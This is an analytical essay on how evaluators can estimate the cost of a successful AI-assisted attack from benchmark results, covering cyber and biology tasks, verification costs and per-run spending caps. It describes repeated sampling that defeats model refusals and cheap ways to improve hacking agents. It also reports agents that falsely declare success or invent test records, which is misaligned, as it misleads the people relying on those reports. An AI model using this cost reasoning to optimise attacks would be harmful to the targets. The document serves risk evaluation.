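If all *n* runs fail, an evaluator can't calculate the price of a success but can still put a lower limit on it. The evaluator can reject, at 95% confidence, any success rate *p* that would give *n* straight failures less than a 5% chance. The borderline value satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For small *p*, the left-hand side is close to *e*^(−*np*), so *np* is about −ln 0.05, or roughly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after *n* straight failures, *p* is below about 3/*n* at 95% confidence.

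If each run costs *c*, the price *c*/*p* is then probably above *cn*/3. The total spending *S* is *cn*, so

cost per success > *S*/3, at 95% confidence

Irregular notes that evaluators could calculate a confidence interval for the cost of a success even on unsolved tasks. The rule of three puts the lower end of that interval at about a third of the money spent on failed attempts. If $10,000 of attempts all fail, a success probably costs more than $3,300, but if only $2 was spent, the lower limit is 67 cents.

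An evaluator who has spent *S* without a success can be only about 63% confident that one success costs at least *S*. If the true price were exactly *S*, the evaluator would still see nothing but failures 37% of the time. *SQG-Differential Evolution for difficult optimization problems under a tight function evaluation budget* (2017) uses the whole of *S* as the lower limit for optimisation algorithms.

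Under the rule, an evaluator has to spend $3,000 on runs and see no success to support a claim that a success costs more than $1,000, a third of that amount. The test may fail even when the claim is true. If a success really costs $10,000 on average, there is still a 26% chance of at least one in the first $3,000 of runs.

The limit also applies only to the model, harness and per-run cap used in the test. Better tools or longer runs might solve the task at once. Evaluators also have to count the spending separately for each task. If they spend $500 on each of twenty tasks and the model fails them all, the limit for any particular task is $167. They can use the full $10,000 only to draw a conclusion about the average success rate over the twenty, which is less useful because tasks differ so much in difficulty.

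### When some tasks are harder than others

Anthropic's results on CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities in real open-source programs, show how much this matters. The model reads the code and a short description of a flaw, then must write an input that crashes the program. Crashing the program is an early step towards an attack, well short of a working exploit.

According to Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9% of the vulnerabilities when it had one trial at each and could spend at most $2. With 30 trials at each and no such limit, it reproduced 66.7%. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that trials in the 30-trial test cost $1.53 on average, and that the successful ones averaged $0.81, so 30 trials cost about $45 per task.

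A third of the tasks remained unsolved after 30 trials, even though the extra spending could only have helped. If every task had the same 28.9% chance of being solved in each trial, only about one in 28,000 would have remained unsolved. The model also sometimes crashed the fixed version of a program, which meant it had found a different flaw from the one described. It did this for 5% of programs with one trial and for over 33% with 30. If the programs were all equally difficult, the figure for 30 trials would have been 79%.

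So the 28.9% is an average over tasks that Sonnet 4.5 solves easily and tasks that it rarely or never solves. With repeated trials it soon solves the easy ones, and further trials add few new successes. Something similar happened on Cybench, the set of competition hacking challenges. Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of them with ten attempts each and only a little over 80% with thirty. It also did better with one attempt than the older Claude Opus 4.1 did with ten.

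A single price per success for a whole benchmark can therefore vary widely depending on how it is averaged. For example, two tasks might cost $1 a run and have success rates of 50% and 0.5%. The average success rate is 25.25%, and dividing $1 by that rate gives about $4 per success. But the first task costs $2 per success and the second costs $200, and the average of those two prices is $101.

The two figures apply to different attackers. Someone with thousands of targets, half of them easy and half hard, can try each one once and pay $4 per success, with nearly all the successes against easy targets. Someone who has to break into one particular target, without knowing whether it is easy or hard, faces an average cost of $101. The average of the tasks' costs per success is always at least as high as the cost calculated from the average success rate, and the two are equal only if all the tasks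 are equally hard.

On CyberGym, an attacker who tried each program once would pay at most about $7 ($2/0.289) per vulnerability reproduced. Running 30 trials on every program would cost about $69 per vulnerability reproduced, though an attacker who stopped at the first success on each program would pay less.

Erol and colleagues average the prices of the individual problems, which suits someone who needs all of them solved. Their frontier includes a human expert, which caps the price of each problem. Without that cap, the average may not exist.

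To see why, suppose the success rates of the tasks follow a Beta distribution, a common way to describe how a probability varies between cases. Its density is proportional to *p*^(*α* − 1)(1 − *p*)^(*β* − 1), and the smaller *α* is, the more tasks have success rates close to zero. If *α* is greater than 1, the mean cost per success is

*c* × (*α* + *β* − 1)/(*α* − 1)

With *α* = *β* = 2 and runs that cost $1 each, the average success rate is 50% and the mean cost of one success is $3. The mean cost grows without limit as *α* falls towards 1, and it is infinite when *α* is 1 or less.

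This happens even when success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100% (*α* = *β* = 1). At $1 a run, tasks with success rates between 10% and 100% add $2.30 to the mean cost per success. Tasks between 1% and 10% are a tenth as common but cost ten times as much, so they also add $2.30. Each tenfold lower band adds the same amount, without end, even though half of the tasks cost $2 or less per success.

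A real benchmark has a limited number of tasks, so its average is finite if the model can solve them all. But one or two of the hardest tasks may account for most of that average, and a larger benchmark tends to have a higher one because it is likely to include harder tasks. A better summary is the share of tasks that a model solves within a given budget per task. For example, "two-thirds of the vulnerabilities for about $45 each" is meaningful however hard the last third is.

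### Why progress slows down

The same slowdown appears outside hacking. Brown and colleagues had language models attempt mathematics and programming problems up to 10,000 times each. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in open-source software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000. If the problems within each set had been equally hard, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct would have fixed practically all the bugs and Gemma-2B would have solved about 86% of the programming problems.

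Repeated attempts with a weaker model can cost less and succeed more often than a single attempt with a stronger one. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total, or about 12 cents per fixed bug. A single attempt per bug with GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39, or about 54 cents per fixed bug. But repetition doesn't help if the model can't do the task at all. The Pythia models didn't solve any of the programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

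Brown and colleagues found that the curves often followed a power law. If *C* is the share of problems solved after *k* attempts, then −log *C* is roughly proportional to *k*^(−*b*) for some positive constant *b*. When most problems have been solved, −log *C* nearly equals the share still unsolved. With *b* = 0.5, cutting that share by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many attempts. The fit was poor for some models on formal proofs.

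This was puzzling, because the chance of failing any single problem *k* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*k*, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked this on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests that models are supposed to refuse. The chance of repeated failure did shrink exponentially for each problem or request, and it followed a power law only when averaged over all of them.

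This happens because different problems dominate the average at different stages. After ten attempts, most problems with a 50% success rate have been solved, and after a thousand, so have most of those with a 1% rate. The problems still unsolved have lower and lower success rates. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the share unsolved after *k* attempts is exactly 1/(*k* + 1), even though each problem's own chance of remaining unsolved falls exponentially.

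Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the link holds in both directions. The average follows a power law with exponent *b* exactly when the density of success rates near zero behaves like *p*^(*b* − 1). For a Beta distribution, *b* equals *α*. The mean number of attempts is the sum, over *k* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, of the share of tasks still unsolved after *k* attempts. That sum, and so the mean cost, is finite only if *b* is greater than 1. An evaluator who sees the unsolved share shrink more slowly than 1/*k* should therefore not publish an average price.

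Llama 3 8B Instruct didn't fit the pattern. With repeated attempts to get around its refusals, the average failure rate fell faster than any power law. The model complied with every harmful request within the permitted number of attempts, so no very hard requests remained to slow that fall.

Power laws may be more common in benchmarks than in real life. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect the pattern arises partly because benchmark designers deliberately choose problems with a wide range of difficulty, and partly because researchers are more likely to study a curve that looks interesting. The world's computer networks weren't designed to span a range of difficulty, so the mix of easy and hard targets facing a real attacker could be quite different.

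Attackers can also change how success rates are spread across requests without changing the average, and an evaluator who looks only at the average single-try rate would miss this. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put 100 malicious requests to two Llama 2 chat models, with 49 samples at each of 49 settings, some of which made the output more random. As the output became more random, the average success rate of a single try stayed at about 20%, except at the most random settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose considerably. Many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, but others went from practically no chance to a small one, and 49 tries are often enough to turn a small chance into a success.

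### Predicting the next thousand attempts

The two published percentages are not enough to estimate how much more it would cost to reproduce the remaining third of the CyberGym vulnerabilities. If we ignore the different spending limits, both percentages fit a Beta distribution of per-task success rates with *α* of about 0.24. Under that distribution, halving the unsolved third would take about 18 times as many trials and cost roughly $800 per task. But the percentages fit equally well if Sonnet 4.5 can never solve a third of the tasks and solves each of the others 43% of the time, in which case spending more would not reproduce any of the remaining third.

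The results after five or ten trials would help to tell these two cases apart. In the first case the score would still be climbing at thirty trials, while in the second nearly all the progress would come within the first ten. A better model can solve at least some of the remaining tasks. *CyberGym*, a web page that summarises the benchmark, reports a score of 83% for Claude Mythos Preview with one attempt per task. If the tasks were the same, Mythos solved at least one in six of the tasks that Sonnet 4.5 had failed thirty times.

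Predictions of this kind matter because a developer can run perhaps a hundred attempts per task, while its users together may make millions. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) compared prediction methods. The most common one fits a straight line to the logarithms of the early results and extends it. This method is unreliable, partly because the points it fits all come from the same few runs. It sometimes predicted that a model would solve more than 100% of the problems.

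Their own method finds the Beta distribution that makes the observed numbers of successes and attempts on each problem most likely, then averages 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* over that distribution. They also make each new attempt on a problem with the fewest successes so far. For large *k*, the model will almost certainly solve an easy problem whether its success rate is 25% or 75%, so additional attempts are more useful on hard problems.

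They tested this on programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests, for which other researchers had recorded 10,000 attempts each. Their predictions for up to 1,000 attempts were closer to the recorded results than those of older methods. The choice of problems clearly helped in some of their simulations, but they had trouble showing how much of the improvement it explained on the real data. They couldn't check success rates below one in 10,000, and warn that large developers need to predict behaviour over far more than 10,000 attempts.

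The method assumes that every problem has some chance of success, however small, so it can't allow for a group of impossible tasks like the one that might explain the CyberGym results. It also assumes that each attempt starts afresh. Kazdan and colleagues point out that this rules out agents that reflect on their mistakes, repair code after an error message or adapt a prompt after a refusal. All the formulas based on a fixed *p* have the same limitation. A hacker often learns something about the target from a failed first attempt. If that improves the chance of success on the next attempt, *c*/*p* overstates the price. It understates the price if a failed attempt alerts the defender, who may then close the hole before the attacker tries again.

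## What if the attacker cannot tell whether an attempt worked?

The price *c*/*p* assumes that the attacker can tell, at no cost, when a run has worked. Suppose a model gives 100 different answers to a question and one of them is right. Pass@100 counts the question as solved, but someone who can't pick out the right answer is no better off than after the first try. *Sample, Mix, or Verify* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, given thousands of tries at each of 128 mathematics problems, produced at least one correct answer to 98% of them. Its most common answer was correct for only about 43% of the problems.

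A verifier is any means of telling whether an attempt worked. In a hacking test, the verifier is the flag. For other tasks it may be an expert, a laboratory experiment or the real target, and using it may cost far more than the attempt did.

### Tasks that signal their own success

Hackers have many easy ways to check whether an attempt worked. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that a correctly deciphered message is readable, and that a successful break-in gives the attacker new access. Irregular adds that such attacks need "no physical logistics", so the same software can make an attempt and check it.

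Programmers have long found bugs by fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and watches for crashes. A large campaign can find tens of thousands of bugs because each crash shows that something is wrong. A language model that reads source code for flaws produces only hypotheses, as *AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains, and developers have to check them one by one. More computing produces more reports, but it doesn't produce more confirmed bugs once the developers checking them are fully occupied.

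The $90 per severe flaw in Carlini and colleagues' experiment on Chrome extensions did not include this human work. If checking each of the 54 extensions the model flagged had taken $100 of an expert's time, each severe flaw would have cost $1,890.

Zhao and colleagues reduce the human work by having agents write a small test program that triggers each suspected bug. Unsupervised agents tend to declare success, and some write convincing tests that don't work or invent records of running them. So one agent first examines the report and throws out obvious mistakes, a second writes the test, and a third reruns it independently. The system found 121 new bugs from more than 2,000 reports on software such as Firefox and OpenSSL, and developers have confirmed 108 of them. Attackers could automate their checks in the same way, so the cost of a check in software is likely to fall for them too.

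Once a break-in is complete, "you either breached the system or you didn't," as Wei writes in *The “Bubble” of Risk*. But an attacker also needs to know whether an exploit works before using it, and signals of success are less dependable at that stage. In *From Runnable to Verifiable*, Chen (2026) examined a public collection of 102 scripts, from research on AI agents, that were supposed to reproduce known vulnerabilities. Chen reran 30 of the cases that had signalled success, this time on software in which the vulnerability had been repaired, and 20 still signalled success.

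One script was meant to exploit a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It passed an empty value straight to one of the library's functions, which crashes any version, so the crash had nothing to do with the flaw. Another script's attack worked, but the script reported failure because it checked for a file that the attack never created. Overall, the scripts' built-in checks reported success for 60% of the attacks that worked and 55% of those that failed. These percentages are rough because the sample is small and comes from one collection. An attacker with a script like these would often have to try it on a real target to find out whether it works.

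### Adding the cost of checking

If each attempt costs *c* to make and *v* to check, and the check is always right, an attacker still needs 1/*p* attempts on average. The expected cost per success becomes

(*c* + *v*)/*p*

Irregular's cryptographic challenge had a run cost of $3.81 and a success rate of 1.7%. The table keeps those two figures and varies the cost of a check:

| Cost of one check | Cost per success | The same with free inference | The same with twice the success rate |
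|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $224 | $0 | $112 |
| $100 | $6,100 | $5,900 | $3,100 |
| $10,000 | $588,000 | $588,000 | $294,000 |

Free inference saves the attacker $224 in every row. That is the total cost when checking is free, but less than 0.05% of the total when each check costs $10,000. Doubling the success rate halves the cost in every row, because the attacker needs half as many runs and checks.

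A more capable model can therefore be worth a much higher price. If it succeeded half the time, the $588,000 would fall to about $20,000, or to about $21,000 if its runs cost a hundred times as much as before. When checks are free, a hundredfold cut in token prices and a hundredfold rise in the success rate reduce the cost equally, but when checks are expensive, evaluators should worry much more about a rise in the success rate.

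### A cheap screen before the costly check

If checking whether an attempt worked costs $10,000, an attacker would not want to check all of the roughly 59 attempts that a success takes on average. The attacker could first weed out most of the failures with a cheap test, such as a simulation or a second model's opinion.

Suppose this screen costs *s* per attempt, accepts a share *τ* of the successes and wrongly accepts a share *f* of the failures. For each attempt, the chance of a success that passes the screen is *pτ*, and the chance of a failure that passes is (1 − *p*)*f*. The attacker pays *v* only for attempts that pass. Dividing the average cost of an attempt by *pτ* gives

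cost per success = (*c* + *s*)/(*pτ*) + *v* × [1 + (1 − *p*)*f*/(*pτ*)]

The first term pays for making and screening the attempts. The second pays for one costly check of the real success, plus the checks wasted on failures that got through. With a $10,000 check, the same run cost and success rate as before, and a screen that costs practically nothing, the results are:

| Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Cost per success |
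|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% (no screen) | $588,000 |
| 60% | 55% | $540,000 |
| 100% | 10% | $68,000 |
| 100% | 1% | $16,000 |
| 50% | 1% | $22,000 |
| 10% | 0.01% | $12,800 |

A screen with 1% false positives and no misses cuts the cost from $588,000 to about $16,000, because the attacker pays for about 1.6 costly checks per success instead of 59. A screen as poor as the built-in checks Chen examined (second row) saves very little.

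Missing half of the successes raises the attacker's cost only from $16,000 to $22,000, because each success then takes, on average, $224 more in runs and about 0.6 more wasted checks. In the last row, the screen is so strict that it throws away nine successes in ten, and inference accounts for $2,200 of the $12,800 total. Cheap inference therefore regains some of its importance when the screen is good, since the attacker can generate a great many attempts and check only the most promising. But the total can't go below $10,000, the cost of checking the attempt that works.

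Two screens in a row that each accept 10% of failures will together let through 1%, but only if their mistakes are unrelated. Iyengar looked at recorded verdicts from eight language models that had judged answers to a set of 500 mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models. Replacing a single verdict with the majority of nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. But on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the extra verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the share of questions answered correctly by up to 4.8 percentage points.

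Combining judges more carefully may work better. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) describes Weaver, which merges the scores of several unreliable verifiers and narrowed the gap between producing a correct answer and recognising it by 14.5% on average. When Iyengar used Weaver's scores, the highest-scoring answer was right on up to 93% of the 500 mathematics problems, compared with about 81% using the judges. On GPQA it was right only about 43% of the time, which was worse than using a single judge.

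So an attacker can't assume that a screen that works on one kind of task will work on another. Iyengar's solution is to try the options on a small set of tasks with known answers. An experienced criminal may have such a set, but a novice who needs the model because they lack expertise probably doesn't.

### When there is no final check

Some attackers can't afford the costly check, or have none, so they have to act on whatever the screen accepts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that this limits how often they can succeed, no matter how much computing they use.

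If someone keeps trying until the screen accepts an attempt, the chance that this attempt is a real success is

*pτ* / [*pτ* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

With a success rate of 1.7% and a screen that accepts every success and 1% of failures, the chance that an accepted attempt is a real success is 63%. If the screen accepts 10% of failures, the chance drops to 15%. These figures are ceilings, because more attempts make it likelier that the screen will accept something but don't make an accepted attempt likelier to be real. Iyengar gives the exact chance of ending up with a real success within *N* attempts as the ceiling multiplied by 1 − (1 − *A*)^*N*, where *A* is the chance that the screen accepts any one attempt. With the screen that accepts 1% of failures, a hundred attempts give a 59% chance, and a million would add only four percentage points.

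Stroebl and colleagues studied this with programming problems. Their verifier was the short set of tests that comes with each problem, and they used a much longer set to check which accepted programs were correct. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the short tests contained only whole numbers. Weaker models' accepted programs were more often wrong, so some of those models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries.

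They then attached a penalty to wrong programs that passed the tests. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best policy for all four Llama models they examined was to stop after at most five attempts, even if computing was free. The models usually solve easy problems within a few attempts. The remaining problems are harder, so a program that passes their tests is more likely to be wrong. When the penalty was high enough, the best policy was to make no attempts.

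These results come from short programming exercises, and Stroebl and colleagues do not estimate the right penalty for any real use. Their argument also depends on false positives, so it doesn't apply to a captured flag or a computer-checked mathematical proof, because those checks practically never accept a failure. They note that missed successes are less of a problem, since one can try again.

That last point assumes that another try is possible. With only one attempt, a screen can lower the success rate. Iyengar studied agents repairing real software bugs, with a language model screening the repairs. When the agent had one attempt at each bug, the screen lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected some good repairs and the agent could not try again.

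Iyengar also confirms that the verifier's errors depend on the model it is checking. Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of accepted programs were wrong when the model was weak. Iyengar instead measured the share of wrong programs that the tests accepted, which was higher for strong models, rising from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The two findings are compatible because a weak model writes so few correct programs that wrong ones make up much of what passes, while a strong model makes subtler mistakes that simple tests miss. In the formula for a screen, a better model may therefore raise *f* as well as *p*, which would cancel some of the benefit of its higher success rate.

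### What feedback adds during an attempt

A verifier can identify a finished success, and it can also help during a run, because a model that learns its answer is wrong can try something else. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI, 2026) measured how much this helps and how scores grow with the token budget.

They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, tasks from five benchmarks. Each model attempted each task in ten separate runs, with up to 999 answers per run. In five runs, the model was told only that its answer had been saved. In the other five, it was told whether the answer was correct, or received a score on the medical benchmark, where answers can be partly right. Runs with feedback ended at the first fully correct answer. The researchers also stopped any run in which a separate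 model judged at least three answers in a row to be essentially the same.

The gains below are the rise, in percentage points, from the success rate on the first answer to the rate when any answer in the run could count:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Gain with feedback | Gain without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | +25.2 | +9.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | +16.0 | +12.7 |
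| HealthBench | Medical conversations | +15.7 | +12.7 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a command line | +12.4 | +8.4 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | +7.5 | +5.3 |

Feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. Gains on the other three benchmarks were also larger with feedback, but the differences could be due to chance. One of these, FrontierMath, had only twelve tasks, too few to detect a modest effect.

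Feedback probably helps most on Humanity's Last Exam because the model has no tools there and can't test an answer itself. Without feedback, 98% of its runs ended because the model kept repeating itself. With feedback, it could rule out one short answer after another, and it kept improving for about 13 submissions. In programming tasks, the model can run its code and see what happens, so feedback adds less. On TerminalBench, feedback mostly seemed to save effort, since the models needed five submissions instead of fourteen to reach 90% of their total gain.

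Even the gains without feedback depended on a verifier. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if *any* of its answers was right, whether or not the model could identify it, so someone using the model would need to check them all. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models tended to keep a correct answer once they had it. The +9.3 on Humanity's Last Exam therefore overstates how much retries help someone who cannot check the answers.

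McFadyen and colleagues consider correctness feedback most realistic where an outside verifier already exists, as with running code, and less realistic for open-ended expert questions. Much of hacking has such a verifier, but they had to leave their two hacking benchmarks out of this comparison because every run on them had included feedback. We therefore don't know how much worse the agents would have done without it.

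Wei and colleagues, at Princeton, used the success signal to improve a hacking agent. They started with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model, and tested it on 36 challenges from a hacking competition for high-school students. The agent solved 58% on a single attempt. They raised this to above 81% with eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, which would cost less than $36 to rent.

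They compared five methods: running the agent more often, letting each run continue for longer, having the model rewrite its instructions after a failure, training the model on its own successful runs, and having it redesign the harness. No method used outside expertise or a stronger model. Four of the five need the success signal to choose what to repeat, rewrite, train on or keep, and the signal also determines when a longer run stops. Rewriting the instructions after each failure was the most cost-effective method. Training on just 33 successful runs also raised the success rate on new challenges, though longer training made the model's attempts more alike, so running the agent repeatedly helped less.

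Part of the 40% comes from allowing several tries, since the baseline allowed only one. The challenges were also easy. Still, the experiment shows that cheap checking can lower the price of a success both by making retries useful and by raising *p*. If attackers can improve the agent this cheaply, an evaluator who uses a fixed agent will overestimate the price.

The Princeton researchers add the condition that the attacker must be able to start again from the same position. Someone trying to break a program on their own computer can reset it as often as they like. A live system may lock the account after several wrong passwords or block the attacker's address. The attacker then has to practise on a copy of the target, and the value of that practice depends on how good the copy is.

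### When the check is a physical experiment

A model can answer a biology question in seconds, but an attacker may need a laboratory and weeks of effort to find out whether the answer works. Computer predictions can help screen answers, but only to a limited extent. *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) concludes that software filters meant to spot dangerous protein designs can't guarantee safety without "reliable, scalable experimental verification". Someone trying to misuse a new design would face the same uncertainty about what it does.

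A failed experiment is also ambiguous, because the advice may have been wrong or the person may have carried it out badly. Even the costly check in the formula therefore misses some successes. Suppose a novice can make correct advice work only one time in ten. At $10,000 an experiment and a 1.7% chance that the advice is right, the expected cost rises from $588,000 to $5.9 million. The novice also learns little from each failure about what to change, whereas a hacking agent can often read an error message.

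Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much models help novices in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants worked alone on tasks chosen for their relevance to biosecurity, and could try each one as often as they liked. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to use the internet only, and the other half to use the internet plus leading models from mid-2025 with the safety classifiers switched off.

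Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If each participant counts as one run of up to 156 hours, a success took roughly 3,000 hours of work with AI and 2,400 without. There were too few successes for the difference between the groups to be meaningful, but the price of tokens hardly matters when one success takes thousands of hours. Even with unlimited attempts, success was unlikely because each attempt used up some of the participants' limited time.

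People with AI did get further on most of the intermediate steps, and a later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the others, but their requests were correct about as often. The transcripts show that the models frequently gave wrong details, which novices had no quick way to notice.

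The trial may understate what newer models can do. It may also overstate how well a novice would do alone, because the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and judged whether each task had succeeded. Someone without that help would have to set up a laboratory and judge the results themselves.

Evaluators face the same expensive check. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, calls studies of this kind "expensive, slow, and ethically constrained". Most biological evaluations therefore use written questions with known answers. Dividing the cost of a run by the success rate on these questions gives the cost per correct answer for someone who already has the answer key.

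## How much should be spent on each attempt before starting again?

Where checking whether a run succeeded costs little, as in much of hacking, the attacker's main remaining decision is when to give up on a run. A longer run costs more and is more likely to succeed, so *c* and *p* both depend on that decision, although the formula *c*/*p* treats them as fixed. The attacker wants the spending cap per run that makes *c*/*p* as small as possible. An evaluator who tests with a different cap will overestimate the cost of a success.

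### What larger budgets bought

In the joint study by AISI and Irregular, about 8% of tasks were solved only after between 10 and 50 million tokens. AISI capped its runs at 50 million tokens, and Irregular capped its runs at 1,000 turns. A model can't process that much text at once, so the harness condensed the earlier history as the run went on. The models dated from November 2025 or earlier. The most recent ones could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allowed, while the older ones gained less.

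Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI's individual runs cost about $10 on average and never as much as $60. Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 on easier challenges to about $20 on most hard ones, with a few close to $100.

The two organisations also worked out the cost per success at different caps on their difficult challenges. The cost was high at low caps, where hardly any run succeeds, then fell and rose again as the cap increased. AISI attributes the rise to runs that continue after the agent has made a fatal mistake or met a problem it can't solve. But a success rate that grows with the logarithm of the budget is enough to produce the same shape.

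### Where the price turns

Suppose that with a cap of *B* tokens the success rate is

*p* = *a* + *b* ln *B*

where *a* and *b* are constants for a given model and set of tasks. If every run spends its whole cap, a success costs *B*/*p* tokens on average. Raising *B* slightly raises *p* at the rate *b*/*B*, so the slope of the price is

d(*B*/*p*)/d*B* = (*p* − *b*)/*p*²

The price falls while *p* is below *b* and rises once *p* is above it. It is lowest where the success rate equals *b*.

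Doubling the cap adds *b* × ln 2 to the success rate. If a doubling adds five percentage points, *b* is 0.05/0.693, or about 7.2%. Once the success rate passes that figure, starting again is cheaper than continuing. Comparing two successive doublings shows roughly why. Going from 5% to 10% takes one doubling, so runs cost twice as much and succeed twice as often, and each success costs the same at both caps. The cheapest cap is somewhere between them. Going from 10% to 15% takes another doubling but raises the success rate by only half, so each success costs a third more. The cheapest attack therefore uses runs that fail more than nine times in ten.

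To show why caps matter, AISI imagines a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, a difference that could carry it past a capability threshold. A logarithmic curve through those two points gains 5.4 points per doubling, which puts the turning point at 7.8%:

| Cap per run | Success rate | Tokens per success, if every run uses its whole cap | Tokens per success, if successful runs stop early |
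|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 2.8% | 54 million | 54 million |
| 2 million | 5% | 40 million | 39 million |
| 3 million | 8.1% | 37 million | 36 million |
| 10 million | 17.5% | 57 million | 51 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 167 million | 129 million |

Raising the cap on each attempt from 2 million to 50 million tokens increases the success rate from 5% to 30%, but the cap is 25 times as large, so the tokens needed per success rise from 40 million to about 167 million. At 85 cents per million tokens, roughly the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 in AISI's simulated network attack, the cost per success rises from $34 to $142. If the runs are independent, an attacker with 50 million tokens has a 72% chance of at least one success with 25 short runs, compared with 30% with one long run.

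### Successful runs stop early

Only failed runs use the whole cap, so *B*/*p* is an upper limit on the average number of tokens needed per success. *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* (Lorenz, 2017) gives the same limit for randomized algorithms that restart after a fixed time. For successful runs, the last column of the table counts only the tokens used. With a cap of 50 million, the average successful run would use about 13 million tokens, and a success would take an average of 129 million tokens instead of 167 million. The cap that minimizes tokens per success rises only slightly, from 2.9 to 3.0 million.

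In Irregular's network challenge, successful runs cost far less than failed ones, so the choice of cap could matter a lot. If there was a single success in 24 runs, stopping every run at $7.15, the cost of that success, would have produced the same success for at most $172, less than a fifth of the published $965. An evaluator can calculate the cost per success under any cap from one set of long runs by noting when each success came, as long as the agent doesn't pace itself according to its budget. But the lowest cost found this way tends to be an underestimate. With only one success, the cheapest cap is whatever that success happened to cost, and the next one might take ten times as long.

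As Lorenz explains, Luby and colleagues proved that no schedule does better on average than a single fixed cap, provided that one knows how the time to success varies and picks the right cap. For someone who doesn't know, they devised a schedule of mostly short runs with an occasional longer one, which costs more than the best cap by at most a logarithmic factor. The simple ratio *B*/*p* is also a reasonable guide because, according to *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023), the cost of the best restart strategy is always within a constant factor of the ratio's lowest value.

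If each further token has the same chance of bringing success, restarting makes no difference. Restarts help when a few runs take disproportionately long. According to Lorenz, a median time to success of less than half the mean is enough to make them worthwhile.

### When starting again does not help

The average success rate on a set of tasks can rise with the token cap for two reasons. The model may become more likely to solve each task, with its chance rising from 5% to 30% in AISI's illustration. Or each task may need some minimum number of tokens, so that the model always solves the same 5 tasks in 100 with 2 million tokens and always solves 30 with 50 million. Both produce the same curve, but in the second case, 25 runs of 2 million tokens on every task would still solve only the same 5 tasks.

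An attacker with many targets can move to a new one after each failure and ignore the difference, and the cheapest spending cap per attempt is the same in both cases. For an attacker who needs to break into one particular system, the difference determines whether retrying is worthwhile.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens, and counted the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. These are averages over six models:

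| Benchmark | Total tokens | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget above which ten runs did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

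As on CyberGym, the formula for independent attempts greatly overestimates success when applied to FrontierMath's average. Raising the cap from 1 to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points, so a single run with 1 million must have solved about 51% of the problems. If every problem had a 51% chance of being solved in each run, ten such runs would have solved practically all of them, but they solved only 65.3%. The set had only twelve problems, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain it. Further short runs also failed on most of the problems that one short run had failed.

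Splitting the budget helped a great deal only on the two question-and-answer benchmarks, where the model has no tools and attempts are short. Even there, someone without a verifier would have to pick the right answer out of ten. McFadyen and colleagues did not make this comparison for hacking.

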